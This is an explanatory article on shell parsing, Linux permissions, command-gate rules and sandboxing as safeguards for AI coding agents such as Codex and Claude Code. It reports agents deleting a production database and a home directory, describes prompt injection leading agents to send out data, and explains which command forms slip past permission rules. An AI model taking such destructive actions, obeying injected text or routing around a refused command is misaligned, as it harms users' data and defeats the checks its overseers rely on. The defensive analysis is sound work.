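# Shell Command Parsing and Linux Capability Restrictions as Safeguards for AI Coding Agents

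## How a coding agent runs commands, and where limits can be placed

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run commands in a software project. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. A developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent searches the code, edits it, runs the test, reads the error and tries again. It does much of this work through the shell, the program that reads a typed command line and starts other programs. Commands the agent runs there have the same permissions as the person who started the agent.

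Developers commonly limit this broad authority in one of two ways. One is to parse each command into a syntax tree (the nested structure of commands, words and pipes in a line of text) and check the tree before anything runs. The other is to remove Linux capabilities from the agent's processes. Capabilities are the separate privileges that make up the administrator account's power. Each method can prevent real harm, but even together they do not make a sandbox. The reasons lie in what happens between the model's request and its effect on the machine.

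### From the model's request to the kernel

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, checks the model's tool requests and carries them out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. One tool, "shell", takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the model replies with a structured request to use that tool to run `cat README.md` in a specified directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool request, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool requests.

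At this point the command is still text, and the harness can refuse it. The command gate is the part of the harness that checks a proposed command and returns allow, ask or deny. If the gate allows `cat README.md`, the steps that follow on Linux are the same as when any program starts another.

The harness first creates a new process. A process is a running program and the state the kernel keeps for it, including its memory, open files, working directory and user identity. Linux makes a new process by copying an existing one, so the copy starts with the harness's user identity and environment variables. The copy then makes the system call execve, which replaces the running program with another, typically the shell Bash. Bash receives the text `cat README.md` and works out which program to run and which words to pass to it. This includes expansion, which replaces variables with their values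 and wildcards with matching file names. Another execve call then starts `/usr/bin/cat` with the list of words `cat` and `README.md`, which programmers call argv.

A running program like `cat` can compute on its own memory, but for nearly everything else, such as opening a file or connecting to another machine, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. `cat` makes one call to open the README, others to read it, and others to write the contents to its output, which the harness collects. When `cat` tries to open the file, the kernel compares the process's identity with the file's permissions and returns either a handle or an error. Even this small command makes a few dozen system calls, most of them to load `cat` into memory. A test suite makes far more, and none of these calls appear in the model's request.

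### Users, root and file permissions

Every process has a numeric user ID and one or more numeric group IDs. Every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, which grant or withhold reading, writing and executing for the owner, the group and everyone else. If the process has the owner's user ID, the owner's three bits apply. If it does not but shares the file's group, the group's three bits apply. Otherwise, the last three apply.

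Write permission on a directory is permission to add and remove its entries, so deleting a file normally depends on the permissions of the directory that holds it. Marking a file read-only therefore does not protect it from `rm`.

User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator. The kernel skips almost all file permission checks for root and lets it do things that ordinary users cannot, such as attaching disks, loading code into the kernel and reconfiguring the network. Linux has since split this power into pieces called capabilities. An ordinary user can run commands as root through a program such as `sudo`. The set-user-ID bit on its file makes execve start it as root no matter who runs it. `sudo` then checks in its configuration whether this user may run this command, and usually asks for a password, though administrators of cloud machines and development containers often turn off the password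 prompt.

An agent without root can still do considerable harm. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations. The tutorial was written with shared machines in mind, and Unix permissions suit those machines well because they keep one person out of another's files. But on a developer's laptop, the developer and the agent are the same principal, so these permissions don't keep the agent out of the developer's files. The kernel checks the command's user ID, which is the developer's, and keeps no record of whether a person or a model composed the command.

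The command therefore has all of its user's permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run command-line tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise warns that code an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. An agent doesn't need root access to use `cat` to read the developer's SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects in the home directory, or to edit `~/.zshrc`. The Z shell runs the commands in that file each time it opens an interactive session, so a change there persists after the agent's session ends.

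### Mistakes and prompt injection

According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, an agent might misuse this authority because of model error or prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool output that the model treats as instructions.

The loss of the DataTalks.Club website, reported in March 2026, is a well-documented case of error. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the developer Alexey Grigorev was moving a second site, AI Shipping Labs, onto the same cloud infrastructure, against Claude Code's advice. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys whole server setups and keeps a "state file" describing what exists. Grigorev forgot to supply that file, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. He stopped the job, had the agent identify the duplicates, and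 then uploaded the missing file. He expected the agent to continue cleaning up the duplicates, but it ran Terraform's "destroy" operation on the setup described in the file, which included the live DataTalks.Club site. This took down both sites and deleted a database holding 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

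Grigorev wrote in his post-mortem that he "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands", and he now carries out destructive operations himself. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. That seems fair, but the command was a legitimate Terraform operation that Grigorev was entitled to run. It destroyed Amazon's servers, which Terraform reached using his access, and root privileges on his own machine played no part.

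Prompt injection requires an attacker, or at least someone who has left instructions where the agent will read them. It works because command output, such as a README printed by `cat`, enters the same conversation as the developer's request. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious file that instructs the agent to send customer data to an outside server. NVIDIA also lists pull requests, git histories, project files of standing instructions for agents, and replies from external tool servers as possible routes. NVIDIA treats injection as the primary threat and holds users responsible for inaccurate output. This probably understates the risk of plain mistakes, since no attacker was involved in what happened to Grigorev.

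Mistakes and attacks put different demands on a safeguard. A check that covers the usual form of a dangerous command will catch many mistakes, because they are not designed to evade it, but an attacker can choose another form. NVIDIA reports that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. An agent with no hostile instructions can also end up bypassing a check. A harness normally returns a refusal to the model as output, and the model may then propose another command for the same purpose.

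### Three places for a limit

The path from request to system call offers three places to intervene.

One of the three places to set a limit is the command's text, which a command gate checks before the command runs. This is the only place where a person can read the whole command and reject it before any part of it runs. Claude Code's gate, for example, requires approval for a command that it recognizes as removing the working directory or another critical path, even if the user has written a rule allowing it. Anthropic calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

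Developers can also limit the privileges the process holds. They can run the agent under a separate user account, which gives it its own identity for access control, or remove capabilities so that even a process running as root lacks most of root's power. The hardened container in Anthropic's guide does both and also sets no_new_privs, a process flag that stops execve from granting extra privileges. Once set, the flag can't be unset, and child processes inherit it.

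The last is the set of resources the process can reach. A process that cannot reach the home directory cannot read the keys in it, whatever its user ID. **A sandbox is a boundary, enforced from outside a program, that limits the files, network and kernel functions the program and its children can reach, whatever code they run.** If an approved command starts a script and the script starts an unexpected program, the same limits apply to both. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that when Codex runs git, a package manager or a test runner, those commands inherit the boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask first.

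An engineering post by Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A gate mainly reduces the likelihood of failure. Limits on privileges and resources cap the damage, and they still apply when the gate lets through a command it should have blocked.

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles in their paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Two of them can serve as tests for any kind of limit.

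**Least privilege** is the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to honest mistakes as much as to attacks. Grigorev's agent, for example, was able to remove everything when it only needed to remove some duplicates. For a coding agent, "privileges" has to cover more than root's powers. Anthropic's guide lists four things to restrict: Linux capabilities, the filesystem, the network and credentials.

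**Complete mediation** is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A single command may involve thousands of accesses, such as opening files, so some check must cover each of them, not just the command itself. NVIDIA observes that once control passes to a subprocess, the parent application has no visibility into what the subprocess does. Checks in the kernel avoid this problem, but they can have other gaps. For example, Codex applies its sandbox to its own shell tool, but tools from external servers run outside the sandbox and, according to Bolin, have to enforce their own guardrails.

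The principle also calls for suspicion when a harness stores a user's approval and reuses it. The second use gets no fresh check, even if the file that the command runs has changed since the approval. NVIDIA recommends that harnesses never store approvals for risky actions, although people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder exclude from "protection" any feature that only prevents mistakes. They say such a feature may ensure that a breach is probably deliberate, but it would be wrong to claim that it provides security. A check of this kind can still be well worth having against an agent's slips, even if it does little to stop someone who is trying to get past it.

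### Five sample commands

Five commands recur from here on. Each is something an agent might plausibly propose in the course of its work.

1. `git status && grep -rn TODO src | head -5`

Here, an agent is familiarizing itself with a project. `git status` lists the files that have changed since the last recorded version. If it succeeds, `grep` searches the `src` directory for the word TODO, and `head` keeps the first five matching lines.

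2. `sort -o names.txt names.txt`

The command should sort the lines of a file. The option `-o` names the file where `sort` writes its result, which here is the same file it reads from. The contents are safe because `sort` reads all its input before it opens the output.

3. `npm test`

   npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript. The command should run the project's tests, and it does so by running whatever the project's own `package.json` file defines under the name "test".

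4. `rm -r "$OUT"/*`

The command is meant to empty a build directory whose path an earlier step should have stored in the variable `OUT`, but no step set it. Similar mistakes have happened. After Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation that the deletion command had a stray reference to the home directory at the end. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent testing a script that should refuse to delete dangerous targets. The script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory.

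5. `sudo mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt`

The command is meant to attach a partition of a second disk at the directory `/mnt`, making its files available there, perhaps because the project's data is on that disk. Mounting a disk this way requires root privileges, so the command uses `sudo`.

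## How Bash turns a line of text into running programs

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, lists seven steps for running a command. Bash reads its input, splits it into words and operators, parses these into commands, expands the words, performs redirections, executes the command (using an execve call to start a program), and usually waits for it to finish. The first three steps need little more than the text, but the later ones also use the state of the machine, so the same line can start a different program at another time, or the same program with different arguments.

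### Splitting and parsing

Bash can read commands from a file, a terminal, or a string that another program passes with the `-c` option. The `-c` option is convenient for a harness, which already has the model's command as text.

Bash splits a line of text into tokens, which are either words or operators such as `|`, `&&` and `>`. Quoting turns off the special meaning of characters. Ramey, who maintains Bash, describes three kinds of quoting in *The Bourne-Again Shell*. A backslash protects the next character, and single quotes protect everything between them. Double quotes protect spaces and operators but still let Bash replace variables with their values. So `echo "a && b"` is one command that prints `a && b`, while `echo a && b` is two commands, `echo a` and `b`.

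Bash also replaces aliases while it splits the line. An alias is a name that stands for a piece of text, such as `ll` for `ls -l`. Because Bash inserts the text before parsing, an alias can add operators or keywords that change the structure of the whole line. By default Bash ignores aliases when it isn't running interactively, but a harness or a startup file can turn them on.

The parser then assembles the tokens into simple commands and larger structures that contain them, such as pipelines and loops. For sample command 1, `git status && grep -rn TODO src | head -5`, the syntax tree looks like this:

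```
list joined by &&
├── simple command: git status
└── pipeline
    ├── simple command: grep -rn TODO src
    └── simple command: head -5
```

The `|` binds more tightly than the `&&`, so `head` receives the output of `grep` and nothing from `git status`. The whole pipeline is the right side of the `&&`, and Bash starts it only if `git status` succeeds. None of the words contains a variable or a wildcard, so each program's argv matches the words in the tree. For example, the argv for `grep` is `grep`, `-rn`, `TODO` and `src`.

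Bash finishes the tree for this line before it runs any of it, but it doesn't wait to read the lines that follow. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, note that a shell reads a command and evaluates it immediately, then reads the next. POSIX is the standard for Unix-like systems, and Bash follows most of it and adds other features. If a model proposes three separate commands on three lines and the third has a syntax error, Bash has normally run the first two by the time it reports the error.

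### Expansion

After parsing, Bash rewrites the words. GNU's *Shell Expansions* gives the order:

1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt` and `b.txt`.
2. Bash then goes through each word from left to right. It replaces `~` with the home directory, `$OUT` with the variable's value, `$((2+3))` with 5, and `$(date)` with the output of the program `date`.
3. Word splitting breaks the results of step 2 into separate words at spaces, tabs and newlines, except inside double quotes.
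4. Filename expansion replaces a word containing a wildcard such as `*` with the names of the files that match.
5. Quote removal deletes the quote characters that were in the original text.

The name "word splitting" is confusing because Bash also splits the line into tokens earlier, before it looks up any variables. Greg's Wiki's *Word Splitting* distinguishes the two steps. If `OUT` holds `my build`, the parser reads `$OUT` as one word, and word splitting later turns its value into two. Apart from a few special forms, only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can increase the number of words.

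To replace `$(date)`, Bash has to run `date` and collect its output, a process called command substitution. As Greenberg and Blatt describe it, the shell creates a pipe, starts a copy of itself to run the inner command, reads the command's output from the pipe, waits for the command to finish and puts the output into the word. In `mkdir "$(date +%F)"`, which creates a directory named after today's date, `date` therefore finishes before `mkdir` starts. An inner command that deletes files would likewise delete them before the outer program starts.

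### Redirection, lookup and execve

For a simple command, Bash first sets aside any redirections and leading variable assignments, then expands the remaining words. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, the first word left after expansion is the command name, and the others are its arguments. The command name can therefore depend on a variable. For example, `$CC main.c` normally runs whichever compiler `CC` names, but if `CC` is unset, the first word disappears and Bash tries to run a program called `main.c`.

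Bash then carries out the redirections itself. Sample command 2, `sort -o names.txt names.txt`, is safe because `sort` handles the output file itself. If the agent had written `sort names.txt > names.txt`, Bash would have opened the file for writing and emptied it before `sort` started, and the names would be lost. The argv of `sort` would contain only `sort` and `names.txt`, not the redirection.

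Bash next looks up what the command name refers to. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* gives the search order for a name without a slash: a shell function with that name, then a builtin (a command that Bash carries out itself), then an executable file in the directories listed in the `PATH` variable. Bash stores the location of a program it finds there to avoid searching again. If the name contains a slash, as in `./build.sh`, Bash skips the search and runs that file.

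`cd` has to be a builtin because each process has its own working directory, and a separate program couldn't change the shell's. To run a program on disk, Bash creates a new process, which calls `execve` with the file's path, argv and the environment variables. The first element of argv is the name used in the command, so it is `git` even if Bash found the program at `/usr/bin/git`.

Bash performs expansion and the steps after it separately for each simple command, as it reaches that command. In `cd src && ls *.c`, it expands `*.c` only after `cd` succeeds, so the pattern matches files in `src`. An earlier command can therefore change what later words expand to, even though Bash has already built the tree for the whole line.

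### One tree, several outcomes

Sample command 4, `rm -r "$OUT"/*`, has a small tree:

```
simple command
├── word: rm
├── word: -r
└── word
    ├── in double quotes: the variable OUT
    └── unquoted text: /*
```

The tree holds a reference to `OUT` and no value. It doesn't contain any file names either. In Greenberg and Blatt's version of the syntax, `*` doesn't even get a node of its own, because the shell looks for wildcards in the results of the earlier expansions. What `rm` receives depends on the machine:

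| State of the machine | argv of `rm` |
|---|---|
| `OUT` is `/work/build`, which holds two files | `rm`, `-r`, `/work/build/app.css`, `/work/build/app.js` |
| `OUT` is `/work/build`, which is empty | `rm`, `-r`, `/work/build/*` |
| `OUT` is unset | `rm`, `-r`, `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on |

The first row shows what the agent intended. In the second, nothing matches the pattern, so Bash by default passes the pattern unchanged to `rm`, which fails with a "no such file" error.

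In the third, `"$OUT"` expands to an empty string. According to GNU's documentation, Bash keeps a quoted empty string if it is a whole argument but drops it if it is part of a longer word, so only `/*` remains. Filename expansion then replaces `/*` with everything in the root directory except names that begin with a dot. On most Linux systems, `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` recursively, but that doesn't stop this command because `/` isn't among its arguments. An ordinary user lacks permission to delete `/etc`, so `rm` reports an error there and goes on to `/home`, where the user's own files are.

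The double quotes would have kept a path with a space in it together, but they don't help when the variable has no value. The form `"${OUT:?}"/*` would have been safer, because it makes Bash stop with an error if `OUT` is unset or empty. This kind of accident is older than coding agents. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script for the game service Steam that wiped people's hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion.

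### What the text fixes and what the machine decides

Once Bash has parsed a line, expansion can't change where its commands begin and end, which operators join them, or how far each quotation extends. If the variable `X` holds the text `a && b`, then `echo $X` prints `a && b`, because Bash doesn't send the expanded text back to the parser. Bash also treats quote characters that come from a variable as ordinary characters. This makes a parse tree useful, since a value substituted later can't split one simple command into two.

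Some commands are exceptions because they make the shell treat a string as code. Oil Shell's *architecture notes*, written for a different shell that runs much of the same code as Bash, list `eval`, `trap` and `source` among them. A syntax tree of the original line shows `eval` and its unexpanded arguments, but not the commands Bash will run after expanding and parsing those arguments.

Much else depends on the machine at the time:

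| What Bash consults | When | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases | While splitting the line | The tokens, and so the tree itself |
| Variables | During expansion | The content and number of words, including the command name |
| Names of existing files | During expansion | The arguments that a wildcard produces |
| Functions | During lookup | Whether a name runs a program or other shell code |
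| `PATH` | During lookup | Which file a name refers to |
| Working directory | From expansion onward | Which files a relative path refers to |

Aliases can change how Bash parses a line, while everything else in the table acts on a finished syntax tree. A parser outside Bash that has no list of the active aliases may therefore build the wrong tree.

Sample command 1 has nothing to expand, but it still depends on three of the rows. If a project's setup script has defined a function called `git`, or put a directory with its own `git` at the front of `PATH`, the first simple command runs that version instead. In both cases, the tree still correctly shows `git status`. The working directory determines which project `git` reports on.

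### Parsing shell code without running it

Tools can parse most programming languages by splitting a file into tokens with fixed patterns and then assembling the tokens with a grammar. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018) explain in *Morbig* that shell was never designed for static parsing, which means building a syntax tree without running the code. In shell, the tokens depend on what the parser has already read. Ramey's example is `for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for`, a valid line that prints `for`. The first `for` is a keyword that opens a loop, the second is a variable name and the third is a value. The characters `$((` are also ambiguous because they can open either an arithmetic expression or a command substitution. The standard requires the shell to try arithmetic first.

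Aliases make the problem unsolvable in general. *Parsing [S]hell* (Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2018) describes a script that runs a program, then defines the alias `mystery` as the keyword `for` if the program succeeds and as an empty string if it fails. A later line uses `mystery` where a loop would begin, so that line is a valid loop if the program succeeded and a syntax error if it failed. No algorithm can predict the outcome of every program, so no static parser can build the right tree for every script.

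Morbig, a parser built by Régis-Gianas and colleagues, handles a large subset of the POSIX shell language. When a word could be a keyword, Morbig tries parsing it as one and keeps that reading only if the grammar allows a keyword at that point. Its grammar is nearly a copy of the one in the POSIX standard, so that an expert can compare the two. Debian's *MORBIG(1)* states that Morbig follows alias definitions only at the top level of a script, not inside structures such as conditionals.

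The team wanted to check the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs as root when it installs or removes a package. Morbig parsed all 31,521 of those written in POSIX shell in about nine seconds on a laptop. This is good evidence that the theoretical obstacle seldom arises in ordinary scripts. It is weaker evidence that the trees were correct, because a parser can accept a script and still misread it, and the presenters said in the talk that Morbig should not be trusted yet. The count excludes the collection's 296 Bash scripts, and agents often use Bash.

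Morbig became a working tool, which Jeannerod and Treinen used in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* to survey how these scripts are written. OCaml's *package morbig* (2023) lists a release from April 2023.

Greenberg and Blatt studied what a shell does with the tree after parsing. They built Smoosh, a formal semantics that also runs as a working shell. It gives exact rules for each small step from one state of the shell to the next, and its two core functions take up 1,034 lines. Smoosh passed every part of the POSIX test suite that doesn't depend on language and region settings. Across three test suites, one of which they wrote, it followed the POSIX standard more closely than any of the seven existing shells they compared it with, including Bash. They also found bugs in Bash, three other shells, the standard and its test suite.

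Smoosh models POSIX shell, so it doesn't show what Bash does with its own extensions. It also doesn't solve Morbig's problem, because it uses the parser from another shell, dash. The only bug that one of the test suites found in Smoosh came from that parser. POSIX also lets shells differ. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant places where the standard uses "unspecified" and 17 where it uses "undefined", and Smoosh had to implement one behaviour where the standard allows several. A tool that predicts what a command will do therefore needs the rules of the shell that will run it.

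The arguments a command receives depend partly on the shell's state and on the operating system's files and processes. In Smoosh, the shell's state includes variables, functions, aliases, options, the working directory and the last command's exit status. Smoosh can simulate the system calls and show each step of an expansion without touching the real machine. But to get the right argv for `rm -r "$OUT"/*` from a simulation, someone would have to supply the value of `OUT` and the directory's contents, and either could change before Bash ran the line.

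## Checking a command by its syntax tree

A variable's value can't split one simple command into two, so a command gate can look for the commands in a line before Bash expands anything. It then compares each command with a list of rules. Finding the commands is the hard part. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) lists how eight coding agents did this in November 2026. Five of them, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, built a syntax tree with the tree-sitter parser. Continue had a hand-written parser, Roo Code split the text into tokens, and Cline used regular expressions and checks on tokens.

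### Checks on the text alone

Consider a harmless command:

`git status && grep -n "&&" build.sh`

The command lists the changed files and then searches a build script for lines that contain `&&`. Bash runs two programs, `git` and `grep`. The second `&&` is in quotes, so it is only search text.

The simplest gate compares the start of the line with a list of approved prefixes. If `git status` is on the list, the gate approves the whole line without checking `grep`. The `grep` command is harmless here, but the gate would have approved any other command after the `&&` too.

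A gate can instead use a regular expression, a pattern that describes text, to cut the line at every `&&`. This produces `git status` and two fragments of a single command, `grep -n "` and `" build.sh`. A longer pattern could skip quoted text, but shell structures nest. A double-quoted string can contain a command substitution, which can contain another quoted string, and so on. A regular expression in the strict sense can't match structures with unlimited nesting.

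A tokenizer splits the line into words and operators and recognizes quotes. A basic one drops the quotes and returns `git`, `status`, `&&`, `grep`, `-n`, `&&`, `build.sh`. The quoted `&&` now looks the same as the real operator, so the gate would treat `build.sh` as a third command. Better tokenizers label the real operators and handle this line correctly, but their output is still a flat list that doesn't show which commands are inside a loop or a substitution.

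GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a program that is something between a tokenizer and a parser, which GitHub uses for permission checks in its Copilot software kit. The program tracks whether it is inside quotes or `$(...)`, splits the line at operators outside them, and takes the first word of each piece as a program name, skipping leading variable assignments and keywords such as `then`. It correctly returns `git` and `grep` for the example. If it finds no program name, the harness must deny the command unless a rule matches the full text exactly. GitHub states that the program is not a full shell parser or a "proof of command safety".

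### Tree-sitter and its Bash grammar

Tree-sitter generates a C parser for a language from a grammar file written in JavaScript. The source package of its Bash grammar contains 1,083 lines of JavaScript and 352,182 lines of C. A harness can include the Bash parser as a library.

The parser returns a concrete syntax tree, which has a node for every token, including punctuation. For `git status`, the tree has a `command` node that holds a `command_name` node and a `word` node. Tree-sitter calls these named nodes because the grammar gives them names. Operators such as `&&` are anonymous nodes. Many programs skip the anonymous nodes to get something close to an abstract syntax tree, which leaves out less important details. A gate should check both kinds, because the anonymous nodes distinguish `|` from `&`.

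Tree-sitter is fast enough for a text editor to reparse a file on every keystroke. An editor needs a tree even when a line is half finished, so the parser tolerates errors. When it can't parse some text, it puts an ERROR node in the tree and continues. It can also insert a token that seems to be missing, such as a closing quote. The inserted token becomes a MISSING node, which takes up no text but otherwise looks normal, and a search for ERROR nodes doesn't find it.

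Both kinds of node are guesses about what the author meant. Such guesses are useful for syntax highlighting, but a gate shouldn't act on them, because Bash may parse the same text differently or reject it. The gate therefore has to check for both kinds. The sample code in Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash*, the documentation for the grammar's Rust package, checks that the root of the tree reports no error.

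Bash has its own parser, whose grammar is in the Free Software Foundation's *parse.y*, a file for the older parser generator Yacc. The tree-sitter grammar is separate and cites the Bash manual page. The two parsers can therefore disagree, and Li found a defect in the tree-sitter grammar that can hide a command.

### The algorithm

A gate based on a syntax tree can work as follows. The function `strictest` ranks deny above ask and ask above allow.

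```
function check(text):
    tree = parse(text)
    if tree contains an ERROR or MISSING node, or no command:
        return ask

    verdict = allow
    for each node in tree:
        if node.type is not in ACCEPTED_TYPES
           or node has an unquoted wildcard:
            verdict = strictest(verdict, ask)
        if node.type is "command":
            verdict = strictest(verdict, judge(words_of(node)))
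    return verdict

function judge(argv):
    verdict = the strictest answer among the rules that match argv,
              or ask if no rule matches
    if argv[0] is a known wrapper:
        inner = the command that the wrapper will start
        if inner is unclear:
            verdict = strictest(verdict, ask)
        else:
            verdict = strictest(verdict, judge(inner))
    return verdict

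verdict = check(text)
if verdict is ask:
    verdict = the person's answer, or deny if no one is there
if verdict is allow:
    run ["bash", "-c", text]
else:
    return the refusal to the model
```

For plain commands, the list of accepted node types needs the nodes for the whole program, lists, pipelines, commands, words, numbers and quoted strings, plus the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. Every other type leads to at least "ask", including variables, substitutions, redirections, loops, functions and any type the gate's author doesn't know about.

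A list of accepted node types fails closed, so a gap in the list leads to a question or a refusal instead of an approval. Listing the dangerous types and accepting the rest would go wrong as soon as the author forgot one or a new version of the grammar added one. The library bash-ast, which turns tree-sitter's output into a stricter form for permission checks, also fails closed. It returns an error for a node type it doesn't know instead of silently dropping the node.

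An unquoted `*` can be part of an ordinary word node, so the algorithm can't rely on node types alone and looks for wildcards separately. It should also look for other characters that Bash expands, such as `~`.

**Extracting argv.** The function `words_of` removes the quotes from each word and returns the list of words that the program would receive. If a word contains a variable, the gate can't determine the word's value, so `words_of` inserts a placeholder that matches no literal word in a rule. The loop continues after a variable because a later command may match a deny rule. If it stopped there, the gate would prompt the user about a line that the user wanted it to refuse.

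Wrappers, such as `sudo`, are programs that run other programs. `timeout 30 npm test` runs `npm test` and stops it if it's still running after 30 seconds, and `env` changes environment variables before running a command. The gate checks both the wrapper and the inner command and applies the stricter result. An allow rule for `timeout` therefore approves only the wrapper, and an allow rule for `mount` isn't enough to approve `sudo mount`.

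To unwrap a command, the gate needs rules for how each wrapper takes its arguments. In `sudo -u alice ls`, a gate without a rule that `-u` takes a value would treat `alice` as the program. If the rules don't cover an option, the gate should treat the inner command as unclear. A shell can also be a wrapper. The argument of `bash -c` is shell code, so the gate has to pass it back to `check` and parse it from the beginning.

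**Running the command.** In the final step, the harness passes the original text to Bash, which parses it again with its own parser. Li calls this design a parse-then-shell gate and found it in all eight products. Bash usually interprets the text the same way the gate did, but not always. Li also built ShellPlan, a gate that starts the checked programs directly, without a second parse.

### Codex's rules

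Codex covers only a small part of shell syntax. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the rule files, which use Starlark, a language similar to Python that can't change files or have other side effects. A file might contain these two rules:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", ["status", "log"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git status", "git log -5"],
    not_match = ["git push"],
)

prefix_rule(
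    pattern = ["rm"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Ask the user to delete files.",
)
```

The pattern is a list of words that must match the beginning of argv. An inner list gives alternatives, so the first rule covers both `git status` and `git log`. The decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`, and if several rules match, the strictest one applies. Codex runs the `match` and `not_match` lines as tests when it loads the file, so a user learns of a badly written rule before it takes effect. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows which rules match a given command line.

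OpenAI (2026) published two of the rules that its own engineers use. One allows viewing and listing pull requests with GitHub's command-line program. The other allows three operations that inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. Both rules name specific subcommands, so they don't approve the programs' other operations. Prefix rules depend on word order, so a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. When an allow rule fails to match, the worst result is an unnecessary question, but a forbid rule can miss a command it was meant to block.

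Codex uses tree-sitter to split a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain-word commands joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a substitution, a wildcard or a loop, Codex applies the rules to a single command with three words: `bash`, `-lc` and the whole script.

OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because a rule allowing `git status` can't approve a script that Codex hasn't split. But a rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match such a script either, since the first word is now `bash`. Codex then falls back on its other controls. OpenAI explains that under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex runs commands inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. A user who allowed the prefix `bash -lc` to avoid these questions would approve every such script, and an allow rule also lets the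 command run outside the sandbox.

### Claude Code's rules

Claude Code keeps its rules in a JSON settings file. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the format, which looks like this for shell commands:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(rm *)"]
  }
}
```

The `*` stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(npm test *)` matches `npm test` with or without further arguments. Because the space before the `*` counts, `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program. `Bash(ls*)` matches both. Claude Code looks for a match in the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. A more specific rule gets no priority, so a user who denies `Bash(aws *)` can't make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`.

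According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks before it applies the rules, and each part needs its own approval. That approval can come from an allow rule or from Claude Code recognizing the part as read-only. Its built-in set of read-only commands includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `head` and read-only forms of `git`. Unlike allow rules, deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside substitutions, loops and subshells (groups of commands that run in a copy of the shell).

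Claude Code also handles some syntax that Codex leaves unsplit. It checks the target file of an output redirection against the rules that apply when the model edits a file directly. So an allow rule for `git commit` approves the commit but not writing its output to a file.

Claude Code removes the wrappers `timeout`, `nohup`, `nice` and a few others from a command before it looks for a matching rule. No allow rule that ends in `*` can approve `watch` or `flock`, which also start other programs. Claude Code doesn't remove runners for development environments, such as `devbox run`, so `Bash(devbox run *)` approves whatever program comes next. Anthropic advises users to include the inner command in the rule.

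A line may also begin with a variable assignment, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. Deny and ask rules ignore any such assignment when matching, but allow rules ignore only assignments to variables on a list of safe ones. The stricter treatment of allow rules makes sense because an allow rule that matches too much lets a command run that nobody has checked, while a deny rule that matches too much only causes an unnecessary refusal.

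Some of the special cases show how much a gate has to know about expansion and about individual programs:

- Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` without asking. It asks about `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted wildcard, because a file could have a name such as `-delete`, which the program would take for an option.
- It asks when a line changes to another directory and then runs `git`, because `git` can run scripts stored in that directory.
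- It asks about any command that it can't fully parse and any command longer than 10,000 characters.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't name the parser Claude Code uses for Bash. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says only that Claude Code uses static analysis to approve safe commands such as `echo` and `cat`. According to the documentation, a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic's deployment guide refers readers to a list of the forms that a rule misses and recommends Anthropic's filesystem controls for limiting what the agent can write.

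| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule must match | The first words of argv | The text of each command, with `*` for any text |
| Redirections | No splitting | A check of the file against the file rules |
| Substitutions and loops | No splitting | Deny and ask rules apply to the inner commands |
| No matching rule | The approval policy and sandbox decide | A question in Manual mode, unless the command is read-only |

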